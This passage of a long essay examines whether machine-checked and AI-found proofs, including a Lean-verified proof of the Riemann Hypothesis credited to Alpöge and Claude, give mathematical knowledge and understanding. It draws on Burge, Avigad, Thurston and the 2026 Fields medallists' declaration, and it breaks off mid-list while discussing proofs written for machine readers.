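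The main difficulty is that people test computers before they trust them. Duede and Davey agree that such tests are necessary, but say they only establish that the machine is the kind of thing that can do our reasoning for us. Once people know that, the justification for the theorem comes from the reasoning. But it would be unreasonable to believe the four colour theorem on the basis of an untested program's output. If the belief is unreasonable before the tests and reasonable after them, it is natural to count the tests among the reasons for it. Memory is different, because people can't test their memory without already relying on it.

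Burge's entitlement also lasts only as long as there is no particular reason for doubt, and the soundness bugs of 2026 gave anyone who followed Lean that summer such a reason. To remove the doubt, people had to learn that programmers had fixed the known faults and that several current checkers agreed, which they could learn only by observation.

Burge could reply that such evidence only removes a doubt. If a doctor tells a mathematician that her fever hasn't affected her memory, she can go back to relying on it, and the doctor's opinion doesn't become a step in her proofs. This reply is convincing when doubts are occasional, but less so if users have to update their checkers, audit the axioms and get a second verdict every time a proof matters. The evidence then looks like a large part of why they believe the theorem.

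### Opaque AI with a transparent checker

Burge also imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. If the genius has always been right, other people have good inductive grounds to believe the next claim. But they can't share the reasoning, so Burge denies that they have the a priori warrant that Appel and Haken had.

Duede and Davey think that a neural network is in the same position as this genius. Suppose researchers train one to identify maps that need only four colours, and it never makes a mistake on maps it hasn't seen before. They then give it a list of maps that matter for a theorem, and it classifies them all as needing only four colours. The researchers would have strong inductive evidence, but they couldn't regard the network as having done their reasoning for them, because they wouldn't know what procedure it had followed.

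The situation is different if the system produces something that people can check. Duede and Davey's example is the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each of *n* directions so that no three lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges of the grid. A language model wrote programs that searched for such sets, and one program found a set of 512 points for *n* = 8, where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians didn't need to know how the model had come up with the program, because they could check the points themselves.

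Duede and Davey say a human mathematician can easily check this set, but that means going through 130,816 pairs of points and confirming that the third point each pair determines is not in the set. Most people would write a short program to do this. The set is therefore a better example of their next proposal, which is to pair an opaque system with a transparent checker.

Duede and Davey imagine an AI system that stores a proof too long for anyone to read. A separate program checks it line by line, and an observer could say what the program is doing, such as confirming that inference 15,435 correctly applies a particular rule. If the program finds no errors, they say, people gain a priori knowledge that a correct proof exists. People can conclude that the theorem is true because they understand the checking program, even though they understand neither the AI system nor the proof.

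This is probably the best philosophical defence of knowledge from proofs like Alpöge's, and it explains why it doesn't matter that Claude is opaque. But it works only for people to whom the checker is transparent. Lean's kernel compares types, and its code contains shortcuts for speed, so following it requires knowledge of both type theory and programming. Carneiro and Breitner, who have written their own kernels, presumably have that knowledge, but most number theorists don't, and to them the kernel is closer to Burge's genius than to Appel and Haken's program.

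The final step, from "there is a correct proof" to "the theorem is true", also assumes that the rules and axioms never lead to anything false. By Gödel's second theorem, Lean can't prove this about itself if it is consistent. Anyone who learns a theorem from a prose proof also trusts ordinary mathematical reasoning without having proved it consistent, so this limitation isn't special to machine checking. A reader of a formal proof also has to know that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, which the checker can't verify.

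### Proof as a social process

Other critics think a checker leaves out what makes a proof convincing. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, recalls hearing Haken lecture on his proof at Yale. In 1979, the same year as Tymoczko's paper, Lipton published "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" with Richard De Millo and Alan Perlis. Tymoczko (1986) printed the two papers side by side in an anthology.

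De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against computer scientists who wanted to prove programs correct. They objected that a formal proof about a program is long and boring, so nobody discusses it, simplifies it or uses it elsewhere. It therefore never goes through the social process that, in their view, leads people to believe an ordinary theorem.

In *Accepted proofs*, the number theorist Andrew Granville (2023) asks whether a community accepts a proof because it is objectively correct or because it is "culturally robust". Some flawed proofs were robust in that mathematicians could repair them without giving up the plan. Other proofs turned out to be fundamentally wrong after mathematicians had accepted them. Granville compares his attitude to foundational doubts with how he shops for food. He wants it to be wholesome and glances at the labels, but he traces a purchase back to the farm only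 if something makes him suspicious.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, call a proof formally correct if it can be translated into some formal system. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to do what mathematicians want from proofs. A correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, or may explain nothing, and incorrect proofs have sometimes done as much for mathematics as correct ones. For example, Henri Poincaré's founding work on algebraic topology was full of mistakes, and a false claim about the three-dimensional sphere led him to the Poincaré conjecture.

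This argument is mostly about what makes proofs valuable. People can know that a theorem is true even if it is dull and badly explained. Weatherall and Wolfson also concede that an incorrect proof justifies nothing in itself, and that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments.

They think justification comes from the whole process of looking for counterexamples, trying out techniques and connecting a claim with other results. Without that activity, they say, the marks on the page "do not signal anything at all about formalizability". This is plausible for a prose proof by an unknown author, but it isn't true of a formal proof that several checkers have accepted, because anyone can rerun the checks without knowing how the proof came about.

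#### What happened with the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is a good test of the social view because Hales's proof was refereed under favourable conditions. The problem was famous, and the *Annals of Mathematics* was willing to consider computer proofs. Robert MacPherson, one of its editors, told the magazine Plus that there are "interesting theorems that can only be proved using computers". Journals normally use one to three referees, but MacPherson appointed twelve. Their leader was Gábor Fejes Tóth, a specialist whose father had predicted a computer proof in 1965. The referees were unable to certify the proof, and Plus calls this the "breaking point" for the journal's policy on such papers.

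Hales and his collaborators finished the formal proof in 2014. While doing so, they reorganised the original argument and published a list of corrections to it. Anyone could then run the proof assistants, as often as they liked, to verify the result, which the referees had been unable to do by reading the original argument.

This is strong evidence against the view that only a social process can give people confidence in a proof. However, Hales designed his proof himself, and he and the referees understood its plan. The machines completed a check that people had begun. For Alpöge's proof, machines did nearly all the checking of the argument, so the Kepler case only partly supports relying on that proof.

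The case also counts against Weatherall and Wolfson's claim that mathematicians almost never settle doubts about a difficult proof by formalising it. In another exception, Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked in 2020 for a formal check of one of his theorems because he wasn't completely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin led the project, which completed the check in Lean in 2022.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that people need to use and criticise something before they trust it, but they can do this with the checker instead of the proof. Thousands of people use Lean's kernel, outsiders write rival kernels and publish tests for them, and anyone who breaks one briefly gets wide attention. A kernel is short enough to discuss, and people use it again with every proof they check. The three authors were thinking of programs that each needed a separate proof, which few people would look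 at. With a proof assistant, criticism of one small program benefits every proof it checks.

### Peer review and machine checking compared

Referees do catch serious mistakes. One of them found the gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, before publication, and Wiles repaired it with Richard Taylor's help. But peer review also misses mistakes, as it did with Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem, which was accepted for 11 years.

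A more disturbing case involves a theorem that Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998 but couldn't say where the proof went wrong, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until he found the mistake in 2013. By then he had become a leading advocate of formal proof, partly because of experiences like this. Weatherall and Wolfson say they know of no error in a central, widely credited result that took more than a century of active research to find, but that offers little reassurance to someone who needs the theorem now.

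Machine checking has failed too, but people found the known failures faster. The Lean team fixed the kernel three days after Kumar published his false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The fault existed before anyone noticed it, so those three days are better evidence of how quickly people can diagnose a false proof than of how long a checker can be wrong.

These cases don't give an error rate for either method, because people find only the mistakes they look for, but they suggest that the two methods fail differently. A referee gets tired, skips a step that looks routine, or trusts an author with a good reputation, and these lapses are more likely when the proof is long. A checker doesn't get tired, but if it has a fault, it will accept the same false proof every time.

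The damage is also different, because a refereed proof that turns out to be wrong often contains something worth saving. Solomon Lefschetz's work on the topology of algebraic varieties inspired a joke that he "never stated a false theorem nor gave a correct proof". He had good reasons to expect his theorems to be true, and others could fill in what was missing. A proof that exploits a fault in a checker may contain no mathematical idea, so nothing remains once the fault is fixed. A proof nobody understands lacks the protection that Granville's robust proofs have.

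The evidence favours machine checking on the narrow question of whether each step follows from earlier ones, and the advantage grows with the proof's length. Readers still have to judge whether the theorem means what people think it means, and DeDeo and Duede argue that such judgements rest on accumulated evidence.

### What kind of knowledge this is

Most people who believe that the Riemann Hypothesis is true have never run a checker. They read that Sutherland had tested the proof, or that the Lean and Mathlib communities had endorsed it. Their knowledge rests on testimony, like most people's knowledge of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had formalised it. This is not unusual, provided the people they rely on are in a position to know.

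Sutherland and the others who rebuilt the code have more direct evidence, because they saw the checkers' output. Tymoczko and Prawitz would call this knowledge empirical, because it depends on machines working properly. Burge, or Duede and Davey, could call it a priori for anyone who understands a checker well enough to regard it as carrying out their own reasoning. The empirical description is a better fit for what Sutherland and the others did. They repeated the build, tried different programs and looked for ways the result might be wrong, much as scientists do when they don't yet trust an instrument.

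Whether this knowledge is called empirical or a priori matters much less than Tymoczko thought. Saul Kripke pointed out that someone can learn from a computer that a large number is prime. Her belief is empirical, because it rests on the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, but the number is still necessarily prime. In the same way, the Riemann Hypothesis would not become a contingent fact about computers if people learned it from one. And if Prawitz is right, empirical knowledge does not have to be less certain than a priori knowledge.

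Some philosophers wanted a new label for the four colour result. In 1980 Edward Swart proposed a category halfway between a conjecture and a theorem, according to Big Think. Mathematicians didn't adopt the category and still call the result a theorem.

Whether the knowledge is called a priori or empirical affects how people should behave. If a checker's result gives a priori knowledge by default, nobody has to examine the checker until something looks wrong. If the knowledge is empirical, the checker's version number, the list of axioms and the results from other checkers are all part of the evidence, and someone who claims to know the theorem should be able to produce them or name someone who can.

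## What it is to understand a proof and whether mathematics needs it

Someone who can name the axioms Alpöge's proof uses and the checkers that verified it may know that the Riemann Hypothesis is true without knowing why. Spending eight years confirming every line might not help, because people can follow each step of a proof without understanding it.

*The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) illustrates the difference with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Anyone with a calculator can add them up and get 5,050. A proof by induction shows more generally that the numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The formula works for *n* = 1, since 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it works for some *n*, adding the next number gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + (*n* + 1), which equals (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2. This is the same formula with *n* + 1 in place of *n*, so the formula works for every whole number from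 1 up. Each step is easy to follow, but a reader may still wonder where the formula came from.

A student can see why the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 100 × 101/2 by writing them in a row and then writing them backwards underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, and together the columns count every number twice, so the total is half of 100 × 101. She can then work out similar sums herself. The odd numbers from 1 to 99 make 50 columns that each add up to 100, so their sum is half of 5,000, or 2,500. Induction would also confirm this answer, but somebody would have to guess it first.

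More than a century ago, Henri Poincaré wrote that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another, as well as whether each is correct. The philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad quotes Poincaré in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) and adds that mathematicians quite often verify a proof line by line without feeling that they have fully understood it. Conversely, a specialist can understand the plan of a long proof and leave the routine calculations to somebody else.

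### Understanding as a set of abilities

Avigad argues that understanding a piece of mathematics means being able to do things with it. Someone who understands a proof can justify each inference, and could also have found the proof or others like it. Someone who understands complex analysis can solve certain kinds of problems and apply the standard theorems correctly. People already explain "understand" this way when asked what they mean by it.

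This account explains how mathematics can advance without adding new truths. Number theorists say that Riemann made the prime number theorem possible when he introduced the zeta function of a complex number. The theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896, states that there are roughly *x*/ln *x* primes up to *x*. A definition is neither true nor false, so Riemann's definition was not a new theorem, but it gave mathematicians the ability to study primes with methods designed for smooth functions.

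Avigad talks about abilities rather than step-by-step methods because people can reach the same insight in different ways. To prove a statement about numbers, for instance, it may be enough to recognise it as a case of a general result in algebra, no matter how one comes to recognise it.

Students can learn to carry out a calculation without understanding it, so education researchers often separate procedural from conceptual knowledge. Avigad thinks a sufficiently detailed description of abilities covers both. A student who has only memorised a procedure can't deal with an unfamiliar problem. This suggests testing understanding by asking someone to explain a proof, adapt it to a changed problem and extend it to a harder one. A feeling of insight isn't enough, since people can have it and be mistaken.

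Avigad doesn't require these abilities to belong to a person, and deliberately leaves open whether they are found in students, experts, algorithms, neural networks or whole communities. An AI system that could explain, adapt and extend its own proof would therefore understand it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, uses "understanding" only for people and sets aside whether machines could have their own. The choice between these two uses matters later, because some arguments that mathematics needs understanding don't show that the understanding must be human.

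### One fact with three proofs

In the *Arithmetica*, Diophantus noted that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Avigad compares proofs using the general theorem that if two numbers are each a sum of two whole-number squares, so is their product.

One proof is an identity:

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

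School algebra is enough to check the identity. Multiplying out the left side gives *a*²*c*² + *a*²*d*² + *b*²*c*² + *b*²*d*². The right side gives the same four terms, along with −2*abcd* from the first bracket and +2*abcd* from the second, which cancel.

Lean can also check it, with one command after the formal statement:

```lean
theorem two_squares (a b c d : ℤ) :
    (a^2 + b^2) * (c^2 + d^2)
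      = (a*c - b*d)^2 + (a*d + b*c)^2 := by
  ring
```

Here `ℤ` is the type of whole numbers, including negative ones. The command `ring` rewrites both sides in a standard form and confirms that they match.

The remaining proof uses complex numbers. The number *a* + *bi* can be drawn as the point *a* units across and *b* units up from zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of its distance from zero is *a*² + *b*², which mathematicians call its norm. A sum of two squares is therefore the norm of a complex number whose two parts are whole numbers. For example, 5 is the norm of 2 + *i*, and 13 of 3 + 2*i*. The theorem follows if the norm of a product is always the product of the norms.

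Avigad proves this using a symmetry. Both *i* and −*i* are square roots of −1, so swapping them throughout a calculation that uses only addition and multiplication leaves it correct. The swap turns α = *a* + *bi* into α′ = *a* − *bi*, and if αβ = γ, then α′β′ = γ′. The norm of α is αα′, because (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*) = *a*² + *b*². The norm of αβ is therefore αβα′β′, which equals αα′ × ββ′, the product of the two norms.

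#### What a reader can do next

Someone who has only run the Lean check knows that the identity is true and can use it to write 65 as 4² + 7². She can also edit the formal statement to test a new guess and learn within seconds whether it is right, but she has to come up with the guess herself.

Someone who has worked through the algebra can also see how the unwanted terms cancel. If she changes the sign of *d*, the left side stays the same and the right side becomes 8² + 1², the other way of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. But she still can't see why anyone would have thought of *ac* − *bd*.

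The complex numbers explain that. Multiplying *a* + *bi* by *c* + *di* gives (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*, so the two brackets in the identity are just the two parts of the product. A reader who knows this can adapt the proof. If she needs a similar result for numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*², she can replace *i* with a square root of −2 and multiply again:

(*a*² + 2*b*²)(*c*² + 2*d*²) = (*ac* − 2*bd*)² + 2(*ad* + *bc*)²

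She can also predict how many ways a number can be written as a sum of two squares. Since 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*), she can build a number with norm 65 by choosing one factor from each pair. There are four choices, but swapping *i* and −*i* turns each into another that gives the same two squares, so there are two ways to write 65. Multiplying by 17, which is 4² + 1², doubles the number of choices, so there should be four ways to write 1,105, and there are: 33² + 4², 32² + 9², 31² + 12² and 24² + 23².

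She can even see where the method might stop. To get a theorem like this for sums of three squares, she would want a way of multiplying points in three-dimensional space that also multiplies their distances from zero. There isn't one, and the theorem fails. For example, 3 and 5 are sums of three squares (counting 0 as a square), but their product, 15, is not. William Rowan Hamilton found such a multiplication in four dimensions in 1843, and it gives an identity for sums of four squares.

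Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the differences between them don't affect how it uses the theorem. They matter only to someone who wants to go beyond the theorem.

### What makes a proof explanatory

Philosophers have tried to explain the complex-number proof's advantage without mentioning what a reader can do. In 1978 Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises an object in the theorem. Changing the object while keeping the idea of the proof should then yield a related theorem. For the sum from 1 to *n*, he counted the pairing argument as explanatory but not the proof by induction. The complex-number proof of the two-squares theorem fits his account well, because replacing *i* with a square root of −2 produces the next theorem in the family.

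Steiner's test is hard to apply more widely because it isn't always clear which property characterises an object or when two proofs share an idea. In 2005, Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu tried the test on a result about infinite series and found that it did not fit a proof that the proof's author had presented as explanatory.

Philip Kitcher, writing in the 1980s, thought that explanation comes from unification. A proof explains if its pattern of argument belongs to the collection that derives the most results from the fewest patterns. The complex-number proof also does well by this standard, because the same pattern covers *a*² + 2*b*², *a*² + 3*b*² and so on.

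But so does `ring`, which proves all these identities and countless others with a single method. By Kitcher's standard, the one-line machine check might be the best explanation of all. Hafner and Mancosu made a similar objection in 2008, using an algorithm of Alfred Tarski's. It can settle any statement in the elementary algebra of the real numbers, but mathematicians do not find its proofs illuminating. A follower of Kitcher could reply that `ring` is too general to count as one pattern of argument, but would then need a way to tell good patterns from bad ones without relying on which proofs people already find explanatory.

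Marc Lange offered a different account in 2014, using an example based on the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad. If you type the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in either direction, then type them in reverse, you get one of 16 numbers, such as 123,321 or 147,741. All 16 are multiples of 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this, but makes it look like a coincidence.

A better proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they are *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d* for some *a* and *d*. The six-digit number is then 1,221 × (91*a* + 10*d*), and 1,221 is 33 × 37. Lange finds it striking that the theorem applies to all 16 numbers alike. The second proof explains this because it uses the same argument for every number.

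On this view, whether a proof explains a theorem depends on what people find striking about the theorem. The view helps to clarify what someone wants to know when they ask why the Riemann Hypothesis is true, though it may seem too subjective. The equation that relates ζ(*s*) to ζ(1 − *s*) forces any non-trivial zero off the critical line to have a mirror image on the other side. The hypothesis is that no such pairs exist, so every non-trivial zero is on the axis of symmetry. An explanation in Lange's sense would connect that fact to some feature of the zeta function or the primes. A proof that excluded every possible pair by a separate calculation would not explain why the hypothesis is true.

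Alpöge's proof could contain such an explanation. His outline, in which theta lifts imitate the repeated zeros of a polynomial, looks like the beginning of one. Steiner, Kitcher and Lange all describe properties that a proof can have before anybody has read it. But the abilities Avigad describes belong to readers, and nobody had read through the whole argument when Alpöge released it.

### Understanding as the aim of mathematics

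William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, made the best-known case for understanding in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He compared people who measure progress in theorems to someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes and finds that the list wasn't what he wanted. In a passage that Collas quotes, Thurston concluded, "What we are producing is human understanding."

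Tymoczko took the quarrel over the four colour theorem to be about whether a computer proof gives the same kind of knowledge as an ordinary one. Thurston thought that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that the quarrel had little to do with doubts about the result.

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration along the same lines, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, OpenAI had said that thousands of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. After a problem was solved, they write, other mathematicians used to give talks about the solution, discuss it and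 simplify it until a student could learn it from a textbook. They object to AI companies' push to solve such problems as a benchmark, and warn that if people forget that understanding is the goal, solving problems could work against it. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

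According to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, interviewers asked several mathematicians over about a year and a half how they would feel about a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody could understand. They recorded all the answers before Alpöge announced his result, so none of the mathematicians was reacting to him or to Anthropic.

Jordan Ellenberg, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that 20 billion tokens of unreadable Lean would not be a proof of the hypothesis for him. Alex Kontorovich, of Rutgers, said that he does mathematics to understand, and that he would respond to such a proof by asking how the AI had done it. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained after the announcement that in mathematics the question is "why?" and "this doesn't answer it at all".

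#### The value of truth alone

Other people in the same interviews thought an unreadable proof would still be very valuable. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia and a founding member of the AI company Axiom, pointed out that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis (RH), and a proof would turn all their conclusions into theorems. De Moura said that a proof could be a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first, provided that people had confirmed the formal statement and several kernels agreed. Both men have a professional interest in machine proof, but Ono's point is correct. If a paper proves that RH implies some result, anyone who knows that RH is true can assert the result without understanding how RH was proved.

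*Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, an Economist article that appeared in Hindustan Times, argues that extra knowledge hardly leaves humanity worse off. The British mathematician Marcus du Sautoy says AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer.

Learning whether a conjecture is true, without an explanation, is more valuable when experts are unsure of the answer or when the answer is surprising. Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, said in the interviews that a proof too complex for anyone to read would increase his confidence in a conjecture he already strongly believed, but would not change his life as a mathematician very much. An unexplained counterexample to a widely believed conjecture can therefore be more informative than an unexplained proof of one, since it at least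 stops people from trying to prove something false.

Thurston's argument therefore shows that an unread proof leaves most of the work still to do for mathematicians who accept his description of that work, but it doesn't show that the proof is worthless. It gives people who share their aim a reason to value understanding. An engineer who only wants to use a theorem may not share that aim, and a government that pays for mathematics may want something different from either.

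### Understanding as a source of new mathematics

People who care only about results may need understanding too, if new results depend on it. The medallists call famous problems "landmarks and lighthouses" that mathematicians can use to judge how well they understand a subject. Tao, one of the signatories, developed the idea in *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. According to The Indian Express, he argued that failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the final solution, and that people may never explore the other approaches if automated tools reach a problem too quickly. He called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics.

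*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) opens with a small example of what a failed attempt at a proof can produce. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. He hoped to show that the difference between one cube and the next is never a cube. The differences between 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 are 1, 7, 19 and 37, and he noticed that the differences between those numbers, 6, 12 and 18, go up in steps of 6. Later he found the general rule that repeated differences of *n*th powers eventually settle at *n*!, which is 6 for cubes. He had discovered something true that he wasn't looking for, and he would have had no reason to write the numbers down if somebody had handed him a 13-million-line proof.

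Mathematicians had expected far more from a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. In March 2026 Tao said in a podcast that people prize the problem partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve it. The Algorithmic Bridge, which quotes him, concludes that Claude seems to have used an enormous amount of existing mathematics instead of inventing a new kind. Vedomosti's *FT*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial College London, called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people had built. These judgements are provisional because code that nobody has studied could contain new ideas.

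A solved problem can still guide research if people keep looking for a better proof. Ono said that if AI found an ugly proof of the Riemann hypothesis, looking for a beautiful one would be just as worthwhile as before. But the search may take a very long time. Tao pointed out in the same interviews that the four colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof, about 50 years after Appel and Haken proved it. The search may also attract fewer people, because mathematicians usually get more credit for the first proof of a famous conjecture than for a clearer one.

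#### Ideas from machines

The main reply to this argument is that machines could supply the new ideas. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of chaining theta lifts together. If he is right, at least one important idea in the proof came from an AI system. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects AI to overtake people at interpreting and explaining proofs as well as finding them.

Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, says machines can produce theorems, proofs and counterexamples, but somebody has to decide which definitions are worth making and which objects deserve names. In August 2026 he wrote that no system yet did this. However, he knows of nothing that would prevent a system from proposing its own definitions, and he "would not bet against scale".

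He thinks his argument survives this concession because someone must still recognise which definitions are good. A model trained to rank definitions would learn to pick those that resemble past successes, while mathematicians want definitions that people can build on in future, which nobody can observe yet. But human experts also have to judge by experience, and they change their minds when a definition turns out to be useful. An AI system could do something similar by trying out many definitions and keeping those that lead to shorter proofs or new theorems.

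On Avigad's account, an AI system that could do this reliably would have some understanding of the mathematics. So the argument from new ideas shows at most that either people or machines must understand the mathematics. Whether people need to understand it depends on how good machines become at choosing questions and concepts. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about their success at answering questions that people had already chosen.

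Understanding a proof also has a practical benefit for people who don't control the machines, because they can adapt it without asking a company for help. Alpöge's proof doesn't go beyond Dirichlet L-functions, and a number theorist who needs a wider family can't adapt a proof she doesn't understand. She is like someone who has the Lean check of the two-squares identity and needs the version for *a*² + 2*b*². She could ask an AI system to find the new proof, but she may not have access to the model that found the old one. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, asked in The Indian Express whether ordinary academics would have access to systems like those OpenAI uses.

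### Understanding and the people who use results

In October, Dongryul Kim, a number theorist and postdoctoral researcher in London, discovered that a proof released by OpenAI directly affected his research. According to Vedomosti, the result made his work simpler, but it came without an understandable explanation of why it was true. Kim said it was good, in a purely mathematical sense, that the problem had been solved. But he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet, and he thought this left everything in a very strange position.

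Kim could presumably cite the theorem, but a researcher at his stage also has to become an expert. If he had proved the result himself, or learned it from someone who had, he would have gained methods to use on the next problem. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, of the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes", and that young researchers had had little time to adapt.

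The medallists say they often choose problems to develop their students' skills. A student who works on a problem for three years learns to notice when an argument is going wrong and to judge which questions are worth asking, whether or not she solves it. If an AI system can solve the problem overnight, no one has to go through that training to get the answer. In the Economist article, Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compared this to being dropped by air on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

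Park argues that if such training declined, nobody could quickly restart it. He says mathematicians take 10 to 15 years to train and learn largely by working with people who already have the skills. He expects the decline to be gradual, as universities freeze posts and drop courses one at a time. His main example is West Virginia University, which voted in September 2023 to end its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics. The university was responding to a budget deficit, and AI systems could not yet prove much, so the example shows how a department can shrink but not that AI is the cause. Park worries that administrators will now have another reason to make such cuts, because they may conclude that nobody needs to pay for human comprehension when machines can generate and check proofs.

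The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which announced its formation the day after the medallists' declaration, takes a harder line. Its founders describe AI tools as "a fundamental threat to scientific practice and mathematical understanding". They argue that mathematicians develop expertise by writing and thinking carefully, and that automating either therefore undermines the field. The medallists, by contrast, accept that AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study.

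Members of the association promise not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical texts. They can also join a caucus whose members don't use AI in their research at all. In early October the association had 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus, according to its *Members* page.

These commitments protect the training that comes from doing one's own work, but they are less useful for understanding proofs that AI systems have already produced. A member of the caucus could study Alpöge's code and publish an explanation in her own words, which is the sort of work the medallists want. But she would have to work through the code without asking an AI system what any of it was for.

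#### Can understanding wait?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his response on Proofs and Prompts, he agrees that the true value of mathematics is understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups is already more than any individual can fully absorb. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and doesn't see this as a defect.

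De Moura expects much the same. In the interviews he said that researchers could study a long proof one part at a time. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, James Maynard, who signed the medallists' declaration, told Nature that the Riemann proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people properly understand it. On this view, machines have changed the order, so that the proof comes first and understanding follows, with help from tools that explain proofs.

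Litt distinguished proofs that people don't understand because nobody has explained them well from proofs that are too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime. He expects many mathematicians to work on explaining the first kind, with AI's help. The early signs for Alpöge's proof are encouraging. It shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 within five days, so most of its length was not essential to the argument. It is still very long, but a team could divide it up. Some proofs, however, may stay unilluminating however long people study them, as the proof of the four colour theorem has so far.

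The more serious problem is the work that remains after a proof has been checked. Collas says that checking correctness is now the easy half, while reading a proof, repairing it, relating it to other results and teaching it takes years and falls to researchers whom nobody pays specifically for it. OpenAI's October release alone contained 372 families of results. If mathematicians could properly absorb 100 families a year, this release would take them nearly four years.

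Now suppose that their numbers, and so their capacity, fell by 3 per cent a year. They would get through 100 families in the first year, 97 in the second and about 94 in the third. However long this went on, the total would never exceed 100/0.03, or about 3,300 families, which is roughly nine releases the size of October's. The figures are invented, and better tools could greatly increase how much each person absorbs. But the calculation shows the harm in waiting, because a community that keeps shrinking will never read some of the proofs that one of constant size could eventually get to.

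Park proposes paying for the work directly through "comprehension residencies", in which mathematicians would reconstruct and simplify important machine proofs and deliver an explanation instead of a new theorem. These posts would also let people like Kim build a career out of proofs they didn't find themselves.

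## Proofs written for machines to read

No person had read all of Alpöge's proof when the Lean and Mathlib communities endorsed it, but several programs had processed every line. Many proofs like it will probably never be read in full by a person. Some programs need no explanation of a proof, while others do better with something close to an explanation.

A checker needs every step of a proof but nothing else, so its result would be the same if someone deleted all the comments and consistently replaced each theorem's name with a random string. DeMillo and Lipton complain that a machine-verified proof transmits only "a single bit", verified or not verified, which fairly describes what a checker reports.

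An AI prover searches a library for theorems to use in its own proofs. It can usually ignore their proofs, but it has to find the right theorem among hundreds of thousands and recognise that it fits. Clear names, general statements and well-chosen definitions help it do this. A language model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, and long proofs or near-duplicate lemmas use up that space.

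Proofs also serve as training material. Developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to write proofs like the successful ones. Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProofEvolve* that a new theorem can't affect a model's later work in this way until the next round of training. According to *DAPS* (2026), provers rely on the lemmas they have memorised, which are mostly popular ones, so they need a search tool to find rare or recent lemmas.

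### Finding and reusing a lemma

Suppose an AI prover has to show that (*x*ᵖ − 1)/(*x* − 1) is irreducible for every prime *p*, meaning that no two polynomials of lower degree with whole-number coefficients multiply to give it. When *p* is 3, the expression is *x*² + *x* + 1. The textbook proof replaces *x* with *x* + 1, which gives *x*² + 3*x* + 3. It then applies Eisenstein's criterion, which says that a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 is irreducible if some prime divides all the other coefficients and the prime's square doesn't divide the last one. Here 3 divides both 3s and 9 doesn't divide 3, so the polynomial is irreducible.

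A prover could write out this argument in Lean for every *p*, but Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSearch v2*, show that three theorems in Mathlib make that unnecessary:

- `geom_sum_mul` says that (1 + *x* + … + *x*ⁿ⁻¹)(*x* − 1) = *x*ⁿ − 1.
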